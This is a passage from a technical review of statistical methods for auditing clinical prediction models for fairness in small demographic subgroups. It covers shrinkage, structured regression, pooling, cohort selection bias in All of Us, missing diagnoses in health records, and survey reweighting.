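Riley and colleagues tried it on a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care. The older criteria required 511 patients, or 795 with ethnicity added as a predictor, of whom only about 20 would be Asian. With 795 patients, the average 95% interval around an individual's risk would be 0.13 wide for white patients, 0.24 for Black patients, 0.29 for Hispanic patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. The overall average of 0.17 hid these differences because most patients were white. The actual dataset had 20,413 patients, including 508 Asian patients, and they considered the concern much smaller there.

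When they left ethnicity out of the model, the intervals were equally wide for white and Asian patients, even with only 511 people. This result depends on the assumption that the model's form is correct. If the same blood results implied a different risk for Asian patients, a model without ethnicity would give them precise but wrong estimates. The calculation only tests whether a prediction would change with a new sample, so checking the prediction's accuracy requires an audit with actual outcomes.

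The method can also require more people than a clinic needs. For a model of diabetic foot ulcers, the older criteria gave a sample size of 453, while keeping everyone's interval no wider than 0.1 would take 9,126 people. The larger number came from one rare group with a risk of 49%. Doctors would treat anyone with a risk above about 6%, so a wide interval for that group would not change anyone's care.

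The formula comes from large-sample theory for ordinary logistic regression. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* warns that the approximation works less well with few people or events, and recommends checking the chosen sizes by simulation. Two follow-ups have the same main title. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) cover the time until an event, and Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) cover continuous outcomes such as blood pressure.

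### What over-sampling buys

If 2% of a population belongs to a minority, a cohort of 10,000 that mirrors the population has 200 people from the minority and 9,800 others. If the two groups have the same event rate and sensitivity, the standard error of the estimated difference in sensitivity is proportional to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which is 0.0714 for this cohort. Recruiting 5,000 people from each group would reduce this factor to 0.0200, making the standard error about 3.6 times smaller without enlarging the cohort.

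With a 5.2% event rate and a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error of the sensitivity gap falls from 12.5 points to 3.5, and the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect falls from about 35 points to 10. A sample with 1,000 minority members would achieve most of this gain, bringing the standard error down to 5.8 points.

Over-sampling does not bias the minority's own results if every member of the group has the same chance of selection. Recruiting 25 times as many members multiplies the group's events and the events the model flags by about 25, so sensitivity stays the same on average. The group's false positive rate, AUROC and calibration also stay the same on average.

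Splitting the sample evenly does change the figures for the whole cohort. If the model's sensitivity is 80% for the majority and 60% for the minority, its overall sensitivity is 79.6% in the population but would be 70% in the evenly split sample. The auditor can correct this by counting each minority member as 0.04 of a person and each majority member as 1.96, but the overall estimate is then only about as precise as one from 5,200 equally weighted people.

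The argument fails if recruiters choose people by outcome. Enrolling extra stroke patients from a minority would preserve sensitivity within the group but raise the group's event rate, which distorts positive predictive value and calibration. The argument also fails if recruitment within the group is not random, as when most of the extra members come from one hospital. Copying the records of the 200 people already enrolled does not improve an audit, because the copies contain no new events.

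### Shrinkage

When a group stays small, an auditor can combine its result with results from other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* by Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) compares several ways to do this. One is empirical Bayes, a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian model. It assumes that the groups' true sensitivities are spread around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, both of which the auditor estimates from the data. If a group's observed sensitivity is Z and its standard error is σ, the estimate becomes

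μ + [ τ² / (τ² + σ²) ] × (Z − μ)

The fraction is the weight on the group's own data. It is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a tiny one, so a tiny group's estimate moves most of the way to the mean. A fully Bayesian version also allows for uncertainty about μ and τ.

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average. If true sensitivities vary by about 5 points around a mean of 80%, the typical error for a group with 10 events is about 13 points using only its own data and about 5 points after shrinkage.

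But it can hide a real disparity. Suppose the same mean and spread hold for most groups, but the model's true sensitivity for one group is 60%. The table shows what the auditor would report if that group's observed sensitivity were also exactly 60%.

| Events in the group | Observed sensitivity | Weight on the group's own data | Estimate after shrinkage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 14% | 77% | 68% to 86% |
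| 100 | 60% | 61% | 68% | 62% to 74% |
| 500 | 60% | 89% | 62% | 59% to 66% |

With 10 events, shrinkage reduces a 20-point gap to 3 points. The resulting interval is also falsely reassuring because it excludes the true value. The Wilson interval, 31% to 83%, is much less informative but includes the true value. A tiny group also has little influence on the estimate of τ, so its result gives the auditor little indication that groups differ more than the large ones suggest.

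Borrowing methods make up for missing data by assuming that the small group resembles the others. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational assessments, notes that this kind of assumption often fails in education. Its method borrows less from populations that the data show to be dissimilar. Adaptive borrowing is safer in a group of moderate size, but 10 events are rarely enough to show whether a group is dissimilar.

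*SureMap* (2024) chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimising an estimate of the resulting error. It was always competitive with strong earlier methods and did significantly better in some settings with intersectional groups. These results concern average accuracy, so its estimate could still be inaccurate for one unusual group.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* found that standard tests had the wrong error rates in very small subgroups and came closer to the intended rates once subgroups had about 200 people. It therefore suggests shrinkage or an extra calibration step for small groups. An auditor who uses shrinkage should publish the raw estimate and event count alongside the shrunken estimate.

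### Structured regression across intersectional subgroups

Empirical Bayes moves every group's estimate towards the same mean. Herlihy and colleagues' own method uses the characteristics that groups share, so the estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on data from other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. They tested it on a model that predicts readmission within 30 days for patients with diabetes. From a pool of 73,988 admissions, they drew evaluation sets of 5,000 and divided each by race, sex and four age bands. This gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than 10 people, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

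The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the measure separately for each group, as in an ordinary audit. Call the result Zₐ for group a.
2. Estimate how uncertain each Zₐ is. A bootstrap in a tiny group is unreliable, so average the bootstrap results across groups to get one variance σ², and use σ²/nₐ for a group of nₐ people.
3. Describe each group with a list of features φₐ. The study used one indicator for each race, age band and sex, one for each exact combination of the three, and seven others, such as the group's readmission rate and average number of earlier hospital stays.
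4. Fit a regression that predicts Zₐ from the features by minimising Σ (1/σₐ²)(θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ Σ|θⱼ|, where σₐ² is the variance from step 2 and the θ values are the coefficients. The second term, known as a lasso penalty, sets coefficients to zero unless the data clearly support them.
5. Choose λ by cross-validation. With λ at zero, the method returns the ordinary estimates. With a very large λ, every group gets the same average.

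Across 20 random evaluation sets, this method was much more accurate than ordinary estimates, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still included the true value about as often as intended. Empirical Bayes and the closely related James–Stein estimator were about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to put confidence intervals around them in this setting.

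Structured regression compensates for missing data by assuming that a few broad patterns explain most differences between groups. The indicator for each exact combination allows exceptions, but the penalty will usually remove them in small groups. The main evaluation set included only six Hispanic women over 80. If the model failed badly for them but worked well for similar people, the regression would probably treat the failure as chance.

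The reported coverage is an average over all groups, so the intervals for a particular group may still be poor. In a second test, on speech recognition, the method consistently moved the estimates for the best and worst groups towards the middle. Step 2 sets the variance by the number of people, but the precision of sensitivity depends on the number of events, so a group with unusually few events would have too much influence on the fit and be shrunk too little.

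Even with the extra precision, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in the share of readmissions the model missed. They concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question, and did not count the result as evidence of equal performance.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues proposed a different method, called model-based metrics. They model the distribution of a clinical model's risk scores, given the outcome and patient characteristics, and derive every performance measure from that distribution. This uses each person's exact score, which contains more information than whether the score crossed the cut-off. The method assumes that the modelled distribution has the right shape in every group. In the diabetes test, it produced the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value much more often than they should have.

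### Borrowing information about group membership

Wastvedt and colleagues start from the identity that a group's rate of missed events equals the overall rate multiplied by the group's share of all missed events and divided by its share of all events. In the invented stroke model, the model missed 51 of 120 strokes, or 42.5%. Group B had 11 of the 51 missed strokes (21.6%) and 20 of the 120 strokes (16.7%). Multiplying 42.5% by 21.6/16.7 gives 55%, which matches the direct count of 11 missed strokes out of 20.

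The gain comes from estimating the two shares with models that use every patient, since the identity adds no information by itself. One model predicts each patient's risk of the outcome from their characteristics, and another predicts the chance that someone with those characteristics belongs to group B. Patients from group A and patients who never had an event can then contribute to the estimate of group B's share of events.

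The second model needs no outcomes or risk scores, so an auditor can train it on other patients from the same health system. The final probabilities are a weighted average of predictions from a model trained on these external data and one trained on the audit data. The weight on the external model, α, is chosen to predict group membership most accurately, and it falls towards zero if the two sources disagree.

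Wastvedt and colleagues applied this to a model that helped a Midwestern health system decide which covid-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. Transfer could itself prevent a bad outcome, so they estimated error rates against the outcomes patients would have had without it. They had 3,649 patients for the audit and 8,449 others as external data. The chosen α was 0.004, so the external patients contributed almost nothing. The modelling still made the interval for Black patients much narrower, although the transfer model had missed only 11 events among them. For the roughly 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the older method gave an implausible miss rate of 100% with no interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%.

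The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, group membership does not help predict the outcome. This is a strong assumption for a fairness audit. If doctors underdiagnose other illnesses in a group, its members will be at higher risk than their records indicate, and a model based on those records may miss their events. The estimator would tend to undercount these misses. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their method still worked when they violated this assumption in simulations, but they could test only the violations they chose to simulate.

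### Using patients without a confirmed outcome

Some audits include enough patients from a group, but few of those patients have a confirmed outcome. An expert may need 10 minutes, for example, to read a hospital discharge summary and decide whether the patient has depression. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents Infairness, a method that also uses the patients whose records nobody has read.

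The auditor first picks patients at random and has experts label them. Within each group, a regression then predicts the true outcome from the model's risk score, whether the score crossed the cut-off, and other facts such as age and insurance. The regression gives every unlabelled patient i a probability mᵢ of having the condition. With Dᵢ equal to 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 otherwise, the group's sensitivity is estimated as

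Σ Dᵢ mᵢ / Σ mᵢ

where the sums run over the group's unlabelled patients. The regression must include a constant, the score and the flag. Given enough labels, the estimate then approaches the true sensitivity even if the rest of the regression is wrong. A poor regression costs precision but does not bias the result.

Gao and Gronsbell tested it on a model that detects depression in intensive-care records, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Their estimates of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate between white and non-white patients had at least 43.5% lower variance than estimates from the labelled patients alone. That makes the interval about 25% narrower, equivalent to having 1.77 times as many labels. The gain is useful, but it would make 10 events equivalent to only about 18.

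This method fits a separate regression for each group, so one group's estimate is not pulled towards another's. It assumes that the labelled patients in each group are a random sample of all patients in that group. In All of Us, participants without health records are not a random subset, so an auditor could not treat them as unlabelled patients without further adjustment. The method also needs enough labels in each group to fit the regression. In a simulation whose smallest group had about 40 labelled people, its intervals, like those of the other methods, included the true value less often than they should.

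*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) introduced an earlier method that does share information between groups. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to turn scores into calibrated probabilities for unlabelled people. Ji and colleagues reported consistently lower errors across several well-known fairness datasets. The method assumes that a particular family of curves describes the relation between scores and outcomes. Gao and Gronsbell simulated a case where this assumption was false and the model being audited was less sensitive for one group. The older method substantially underestimated the gap, and with 400 labels its 95% intervals included the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, this fell below 40%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

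### Synthetic test patients

An auditor can also train a generative model on the available patients, use it to create synthetic members of a small group, and test the clinical model on them. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) tested this approach on income data from the US census. For groups defined by two characteristics, estimates from the synthetic data were much closer to those from a far larger reference sample than estimates from the ordinary test set were. The model also underperformed on the same groups in the synthetic data as in the reference sample.

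However, the comparison of errors left out any group with fewer than 100 people in the ordinary test set, so it provides little evidence about groups of 20 or 30. Ten thousand artificial patients contain no more information about a group than the real patients used to train the generator. For the rest, the generator relies on patterns from other groups also holding in this one. If the link between blood pressure and stroke differs in the small group, the generator will probably reproduce the majority's link, and the clinical model will appear to work. An interval that counts the artificial patients as real would also be far too narrow.

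### Pooling cohorts

The remaining option is to find more real people. Riley and colleagues suggest combining individual records from several studies, or from many hospitals or practices, when one dataset is too small. This can do only so much for the smallest groups, because an auditor would need about 30 cohorts like the bleeding cohort to collect 290 events among Asian patients. UK Biobank is large but almost entirely white, so it would add few such events.

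Pooling assumes that the model performs similarly for a group wherever its members come from. If that is false, simply merging the records can create a gap or hide one. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 80% for everyone in one cohort and 60% for everyone in another, perhaps because the second has poorer records. If 90% of the majority's events come from the first cohort, but only half of the minority's do, sensitivity in the merged data is 78% for the majority and 70% for the minority, an 8-point gap that exists in neither cohort. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the gap within each cohort and averaging the results, though each cohort must then have some events from both groups.

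Auditors can also pool estimates without merging records. *SureMap* combines results from several organisations that use the same model, using each organisation's results to inform the estimates for the others. This improved accuracy in every setting tested, and it beat the single-source version of the method even with just one additional organisation. Here too, pooling changes the estimate most for an unusual group at an unusual site.

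A meta-analysis needs the number of events and missed events per group from each cohort, but All of Us does not allow researchers to publish small counts. Without an exception, they could not publish the count of 10 or so bleeds among Asian patients for others to include in a meta-analysis.

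## Volunteers and medical records that misrepresent a group

Recruiting more people narrows an audit's confidence intervals, but the intervals can still center on the wrong value if a group's participants differ from the rest of the group or if their medical records omit some of the events that a model predicts.

Suppose a stroke model's sensitivity is 60% for a whole group but 70% for the members who join a cohort. If the cohort includes n strokes from the group, the typical error of the audit's estimate is

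√[ b² + p(1 − p) / n ]

Here b is the 10-point difference in sensitivity between the participants and the whole group, and p is the 70% sensitivity among participants. Including more stroke cases reduces only the term containing n. Shrinkage and structured regression do not change b either.

| Strokes in the group | Typical error | Chance that the 95% interval includes the true 60% |
|---|---|---|
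| 10 | 18 points | about 89% |
| 100 | 11 points | about 41% |
| 1,000 | 10 points | almost 0% |

An interval based on 10 strokes is so wide that it usually includes the true value. With 1,000 strokes, the auditor would report about 70%, plus or minus 3 points, and that range would almost certainly exclude the true value.

### How selection changes a group's results

Recruiting many sick people does not by itself distort sensitivity. If people who go on to have a stroke were five times as likely to join as everyone else, sensitivity would stay at 60%, provided that the stroke patients whom the model flags were as likely to join as those it misses. If s is the sensitivity in the whole group, q₁ the chance of joining for flagged stroke patients and q₀ the chance for missed ones, then sensitivity among participants is

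s q₁ / [ s q₁ + (1 − s) q₀ ]

Clinical models tend to flag people whose records already show illnesses, medications and frequent visits. Clinics recruit people who come in, so stroke patients the model flagged are probably more likely to join a cohort than those it missed. If they were twice as likely, a true sensitivity of 60% would appear as 75% in the cohort.

A cohort may also attract people at both extremes of health. Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Sociodemographic, health-related, and clinical characteristics and their associations with mortality*, suspect that All of Us does. Hospitals and clinics would bring in the sickest people with chronic illnesses, while volunteers without such illnesses would be unusually healthy. The researchers could not test this directly.

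Suppose that in group A of the invented stroke model, high-risk and low-risk people join more readily than medium-risk people, and that within each risk band the people who join are exactly like those who don't.

| | Whole group | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| High band (30% risk), flagged | 200 | 300 |
| Medium band (10%) | 300 | 100 |
| Low band (2%) | 500 | 600 |
| Strokes | 100 | 112 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
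| False positive rate | 15.6% | 23.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The model and its accuracy for any given patient are the same in both columns. But if a second group had the same mix of patients and its members joined the cohort in proportion to that mix, the audit would show a 20-point sensitivity gap between the groups, even though the model performs equally well for both. Recruiting ten times as many participants in the same proportions would not shrink the gap.

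An auditor who knew the true size of each band could reweight the participants and recover the 60%. *RAILS* (2025) proposes related weights for All of Us, built from national surveys. Reweighting by band would not help if the medium-risk people who joined differed from those who did not.

### Predictors of death in All of Us and in the country

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of such selection by checking whether the same characteristics predict death in All of Us and nationally. They compared 249,121 All of Us participants who had health records with 59,057 adults from the 1999–2018 rounds of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, weighted to represent 224 million people. They fitted Cox models, a standard regression for the time until an event, to both datasets to estimate hazard ratios adjusted for age, sex and race or ethnicity. A hazard ratio is the death rate in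 one group divided by the rate in another.

All of Us recorded 3,216 deaths over a median of 2.8 years, and the survey recorded 9,242 over 9.4 years. Among All of Us participants, 16.8% had diabetes, compared with 8.5% nationally, and 9.4% had coronary heart disease, compared with 3.3%. They were also seven years older on average, which explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues think recruitment through health-care providers is a likely reason for the rest.

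The hazard ratios from the two datasets differed by more than 20%, the study's threshold for an important difference, in 26 of 47 comparisons. In five comparisons, the datasets showed associations in opposite directions.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio in All of Us | Hazard ratio nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic white | 1.24 (1.11 to 1.39) | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.95) |
| Non-Hispanic Asian and non-Hispanic white | 0.95 (0.73 to 1.24) | 0.53 (0.41 to 0.67) |
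| Male and female | 1.78 (1.66 to 1.91) | 1.45 (1.37 to 1.52) |
| Each extra decade of age | 1.59 (1.55 to 1.64) | 2.50 (2.44 to 2.56) |
| Cancer diagnosis and none | 2.79 (2.59 to 3.01) | 1.24 (1.16 to 1.33) |
| Poor and excellent self-rated health | 12.90 (10.41 to 15.98) | 5.03 (4.45 to 5.67) |

The top two rows matter most for fairness. Hispanic participants in All of Us died at a higher rate than white participants of the same age and sex (a ratio of 1.24), while Hispanic Americans in the national survey died at a lower rate (0.87). A mortality model that learned the All of Us pattern would overestimate the death rate of Hispanic patients relative to white patients by about 43% (1.24 / 0.87 = 1.43). For Asian patients the figure is about 79%. The model would still appear well calibrated for both groups in an audit on held-out All of Us participants, because they joined the cohort in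 the same way as the rest.

The analysis included 39,639 Hispanic participants, and the interval of 1.11 to 1.39 lies well above the national figure, so a small sample does not explain the Hispanic result. More participants would narrow the interval around 1.24.

Selection within groups is a plausible cause, and two other results are consistent with it. The hazard ratio for poor self-rated health is what one would expect if All of Us enrolled both very ill and very healthy people. People born outside the US had a smaller survival advantage in All of Us (hazard ratio 0.83) than nationally (0.64). Many Hispanic and Asian Americans are immigrants, so recruiting immigrants mostly in hospitals would weaken the survival advantage seen for both groups.

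But the result of this comparison has at least two other possible explanations. The national follow-up stopped at the end of 2019, while much of the All of Us follow-up probably fell during the covid-19 pandemic, which killed Hispanic Americans at higher rates than white Americans of the same age. The studies also counted deaths differently. The national survey linked its respondents to death certificates, whereas All of Us relied on health records, and hospitals do not always learn that a former patient has died.

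Death rates in All of Us suggest that many deaths are missing from its data. Among people aged 60 to 70, All of Us recorded 6.1 deaths per 1,000 people per year, compared with 11.7 nationally. Among people aged 80 and over, the rates were 17.5 and 93.0. Healthy volunteers can produce large differences, as in UK Biobank, where death rates among people in their early seventies were about half the national ones. But All of Us participants had more chronic illness than the country as a whole, so a death rate one-fifth of the national one in the oldest group is hard to believe. If hospitals miss more of the deaths in one ethnic group than in another, the hazard ratio between those groups will be wrong even if the participants represent both groups perfectly.

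### A small random sample against a large volunteer one

American Life in Realtime, a registry of health data from surveys and wearable devices, recruits fewer people than All of Us but draws them from a probability sample and gives them the devices. *American Life in Realtime* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, introduced the registry as a benchmark for precision health, the use of data from phones and wearables to fit care to the individual. The letter emphasises social conditions such as food insecurity, housing and racism, which it estimates account for 60% to 80% of the modifiable risk of disparities in marginalised populations. People who already own a Fitbit tend to be better off, so their data provide little information about those conditions.

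In 2025 Chaturvedi and colleagues compared the two designs in *PNAS Nexus*. They trained a model to detect covid-19 on 1,038 people from the registry, and it kept an AUROC of 0.84 on data it had not learned from. They then trained the same model on 14,133 All of Us participants who owned their devices, nearly 14 times as many people, and its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.68 on new data. The fall was sharpest for older women and non-white people.

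Chaturvedi and colleagues report a 35% loss, but a fall from 0.93 to 0.68 is a loss of 27%. Dividing the 0.25 drop by the lower score gives 37%, and 35% is possible only if both scores are at the extreme edge of their rounding. None of these percentages means much, because random guessing scores 0.5, not zero. The model's advantage over random guessing fell by 58%, from 0.43 to 0.18.

The drop may also overstate the harm from volunteer data, because overfitting may have inflated the starting score of 0.93. Wearable data are easy to overfit because one person contributes hundreds of days. If some of a person's days are in the training data and others in the test data, a model can learn to recognise the person. It can also learn which dates had more infections, because infections cluster in waves. Either would raise the score within All of Us but not in other data. The 16-point gap between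 the two out-of-sample scores, 0.84 and 0.68, avoids this problem, but the comparison is fair only if the two tests used similar people.

The two cohorts differ in more than representation. The registry's participants came from a random sample and received their devices from the study, while the All of Us participants brought their own. Patten and colleagues found that device owners in All of Us are whiter and richer than the people the programme gave Fitbits to. The owners have also chosen to track themselves, often for years. Different Fitbit models measure heart rate and sleep differently. The two cohorts may also have collected data in different phases of the pandemic, when vaccines and new variants changed how ill people became, or may have identified infections differently. Any of these differences could make a model trained on one cohort perform poorly on the other, even if their demographics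 were identical.

The model plausibly did worse for older women than for other people, but the size of the gap is uncertain without the number of infections among older women.

A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could train a model on 1,038 device owners drawn to match the registry's mix of age, sex, race and income. If that model still did badly elsewhere, demographics would not be the main cause. They could also compare a model trained on the All of Us participants who received free Fitbits with one trained on the same number of device owners. As it stands, the study is good evidence that a model trained on a large volunteer cohort can fail on new people, but much weaker evidence that the cohort's racial and age mix is the reason.

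### Days missing from Fitbit data

Device owners within a cohort also differ in how much usable data they supply. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* (Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,901 All of Us participants who shared data from their own Fitbits. Wear time rose with age, income and education, and men wore their devices on about 3% more days than women. People with symptoms of depression or anxiety wore them less, and the reduction was larger after a clinical diagnosis.

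Researchers usually keep only days when a participant wore the activity tracker for at least 10 hours, a rule that comes from the monitors in the same national survey that Wang and colleagues used. In All of Us, that rule removed 74.4% of the days from people with major depression and 20.9% of the days from people without it. The remaining quarter of days from people with depression were presumably their better ones.

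Part of the difference may come from how Hurwitz and colleagues measured wear. They counted an hour as worn only if the device recorded steps, so someone who lay in bed all morning with a Fitbit on would appear to have taken it off. This rule removes inactive hours from the data, even though inactivity is a feature of depression. It would also be a problem for a covid-19 model, which most needs data from the days when an infected person barely moves.

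The researchers tried several alternatives, such as dividing steps by hours worn, adding wear time to the regression, and matching depressed people's days with days of equal wear time from other people. Lowering the minimum wear time did not solve the problem, because depressed people still had different wear times at every cut-off from 1 to 10 hours. An auditor who applies the 10-hour rule to every group will still test the model on a different portion of daily life in each.

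### Diagnoses missing from health records

The 249,121 health records in the mortality study also leave out most strokes. Only 602 participants (0.2%) had a stroke on record before they joined, while 2.7% of adults nationally said a doctor had told them they had had one. The participants had nearly three times the national rate of coronary heart disease, so a stroke rate one-tenth of the national rate is not credible.

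The choice of diagnosis codes probably explains much of the shortfall. The stroke audit by Souligne and Subbian found 977 strokes within two years among 11,160 All of Us participants with atrial fibrillation. The mortality study found fewer past strokes, with no time limit, in a group 22 times as large. The two studies used different releases, periods and patients, but no plausible difference in health would explain that gap. Two auditors using different codes could therefore disagree about who had a stroke before they evaluated the model.

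Diagnoses missing from medical records because of poor access to care are less likely to be missing at random. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied 134,513 All of Us participants who had both a health record and answers to a survey on access to care. In the previous year, 42.9% had trouble affording care and 34.6% delayed it, with some overlap. Black and Hispanic participants were more likely than white participants to have these problems.

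Zink and colleagues then compared participants' self-reports of 37 conditions with their medical records. For each condition, they calculated the share of people who reported it but had no record of it. For 29 of the 37 conditions, that share was significantly higher among people with cost-constrained or delayed care.

| | Standard care | Cost-constrained or delayed care |
|---|---|---|
| Reported depression missing from the record | 60% | 64% |
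| Reported hypertension missing from the record | 41% | 47% |
| Missing diagnoses per person | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The differences between the columns are smaller than the error they share. Most people who reported depression had no record of it, even among those who had no trouble getting care. Some will have misremembered or described their own symptoms, and the study treated every patient's report as correct. Others had probably received a diagnosis at a clinic that sends no data to All of Us. But a model that uses only the record treats all of them as people without depression.

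The study also built a model to predict a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years, using 52,046 participants with no diabetes on record. It used past conditions, laboratory results, the number of procedures and drugs, and demographic details. The AUROC was 0.754 overall, and it did not differ significantly between access groups. Sensitivity did differ:

| Access to care | Sensitivity | Reported 95% interval |
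|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.4% | 65.9% to 67.0% |
| Cost-constrained | 58.2% | 57.6% to 58.9% |
| Delayed | 57.0% | 56.3% to 57.7% |

The intervals are far too narrow. An interval of plus or minus 0.7 points around 57% would require about 19,000 diabetes cases, but a rate of 0.6% among 52,046 people gives only about 310. If half of those cases were in the standard-care group and a third in the delayed-care group, the 9.4-point gap between them would have an interval of about −3 to 21 points. The study has too few cases to establish the gap, though it may well be real, since people with sparse records should get lower risk scores and a single cut-off for everyone would then miss more of them.

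Zink and colleagues tried to improve the model by adding conditions that participants had reported themselves. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, which would catch about 15 more cases, and the gap with standard care shrank greatly or closed. Adding only a marker for standard care made a small difference. The self-reported conditions also raised the AUROC, but not significantly.

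The improvement may have a simpler explanation. The study excluded people whose medical records showed diabetes, but not people who only reported it themselves. If diabetes was among the self-reported conditions, the model could do better by identifying patients who already knew they had diabetes but whose clinic had not recorded it. That would help correct records, but the model would not be predicting diabetes. Zink and colleagues point out that most clinics would also lack the survey answers.

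Later releases will make such studies more precise without making the records more complete. The current NIH release has more than three times as many health records as Zink and colleagues used. If the additional records omit diagnoses in the same pattern, the gaps will look the same but have narrower confidence intervals.

### When the missing diagnosis is the outcome

Missing predictors make a model worse for some patients, and an audit can detect this if the auditors know who had the event. Detection is unreliable when events are missing from the record, and Zink and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check their diabetes outcomes.

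Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 true cases of a disease. In each group, a model flags 60 of the cases and 90 people without the disease, so its true performance is the same in both. Doctors record every case in group A but only half the cases in group B.

| | Recorded cases | Recorded cases flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
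| Group A, and the truth in group B | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40% | 10.0% |
| Group B, half the cases missing at random | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20% | 12.6% |
| Group B, mostly unflagged cases missing | 50 | 40 | 80% | 27% | 11.6% |

When a random half of the cases is missing, measured sensitivity stays the same because flagged and unflagged cases fall by the same proportion. The measured positive predictive value halves, from 60 / 150 to 30 / 150. The auditor would wrongly conclude that a flag is much less predictive in group B, when it is equally predictive in both groups.

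A developer who trusted that result might halve group B's predicted risks or raise its cut-off, because the record contains half as many cases in the group as a well-calibrated model predicts. Either change would make the model miss more people in group B who are ill, and doctors already overlook illness in this group.

AUROC moves much less in this situation. The 50 unrecorded cases join 900 people who are truly healthy, so they make up 5.3% of the apparent non-cases. A recorded case outranks an unrecorded one half the time, as they are the same sort of patient. If the true AUROC is A and the unrecorded share is m, the apparent AUROC is

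(1 − m) A + m / 2

A true value of 0.79 would appear as about 0.77. An audit that reported only AUROC would show almost nothing wrong with the data.

The bottom row of the table is probably closer to practice. A model flags people with long records, and those people see doctors, who find their diseases. Once a clinic uses the model, a flag may also prompt a test. In this row, doctors record 40 of the 60 flagged cases but only 10 of the 40 that the model missed, so sensitivity appears to be 80%. The model seems to work better for group B than for group A because most of the cases it missed in group B were never recorded.

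The same mechanism can conceal a real gap. Suppose the model catches 45 of the 100 cases in group B, 15 fewer than in group A, and doctors record 30 of those 45 and 20 of the 55 it misses. Apparent sensitivity is 30 / 50, or 60%, the same as in group A, so an auditor would find no difference even with a million patients in each group.

The arithmetic is the same as for selection into the cohort, with the chance of a diagnosis in place of the chance of joining. The error can go in either direction. The diabetes model had an apparent sensitivity of 57% for people who delayed care. If doctors were twice as likely to record diabetes in people whose disease the model flagged as in those whose disease it missed, the true sensitivity would be about 40%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because people who avoid clinics get their diagnosis in an emergency room, it would be about 73%, higher than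 the apparent figure for people with standard care. It isn't possible to tell from the health record alone which is right.

Experts who read the full notes, as in Gao and Gronsbell's depression audit, can find a diagnosis that nobody coded, but they cannot find diabetes in someone whom no doctor ever tested. To find those cases, an auditor would have to test a random sample of each group, including people who had not seen a doctor in years. The test could measure glycated haemoglobin, a blood marker of long-term blood sugar. Testing All of Us participants this way would correct the recorded outcomes of the people who joined, but it would not show how they differ from those who did not.

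## Reweighting the cohort to match a population

An analyst can adjust for the shortage of men and young adults in All of Us by weighting participants, so that a man of 25 might count as three people and a woman of 70 as half a person. The adjustment works if the young men who joined are like those who did not in the ways that matter for the analysis.

### Three ways to calculate weights

Inverse probability weighting starts from the chance that a person with certain characteristics would join. Analysts estimate that chance for All of Us by combining the cohort with a survey that represents the country and fitting a model that predicts which of the two each person came from. If the model gives a participant a probability P of having come from the cohort, the weight is

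w = (1 − P) / P

Suppose the combined data contain 300 cohort members and 100 survey respondents of a certain type. Then P is 0.75 and the weight is 1/3, so the 300 cohort members count as 100 people, the same number as in the survey. If a type has 50 cohort members and 100 respondents, P is 1/3 and each cohort member counts as two people. The simpler weight 1/P suits designs in which the cohort is part of a sample of the whole population. Here it would make the 300 cohort members count as 400, the total for both sources.

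Post-stratification needs no model of joining. The analyst sorts people into cells, such as white men aged 18 to 39, and gives everyone in cell h the weight

w = (N_h / N) / (n_h / n)

where N_h of the N people in the population and n_h of the n people in the cohort belong to that cell. This is the inverse of the cell's representation ratio. The weighted cohort then matches the population on every combination of the chosen variables, but the number of cells grows quickly. Four age bands, two sexes and five racial categories make 40 cells. Adding five levels of education makes 200, and many of those would be nearly empty.

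Raking needs only the national totals for each variable separately, not for combinations of variables. The analyst adjusts the weights to match one variable's totals, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. For example, if a cohort of 1,000 is 30% young and 35% male, and the population is half young and half male, the analyst adjusts the weights for age, then for sex, and repeats until the weighted cohort is half young and half male.

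| | Young men | Young women | Older men | Older women | Young | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 200 | 250 | 450 | 30% | 35% |
| After matching age | 167 | 333 | 179 | 321 | 50% | 34.5% |
| After matching sex | 241 | 255 | 259 | 245 | 49.6% | 50% |
| After matching age again | 243 | 257 | 257 | 243 | 50% | 50.0% |

Each young man now counts as 2.43 people and each older woman as 0.54. Raking preserves the cohort's association between age and sex, so their odds ratio is 0.9 in every row, regardless of its value in the population.

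### Weights for All of Us based on NHANES

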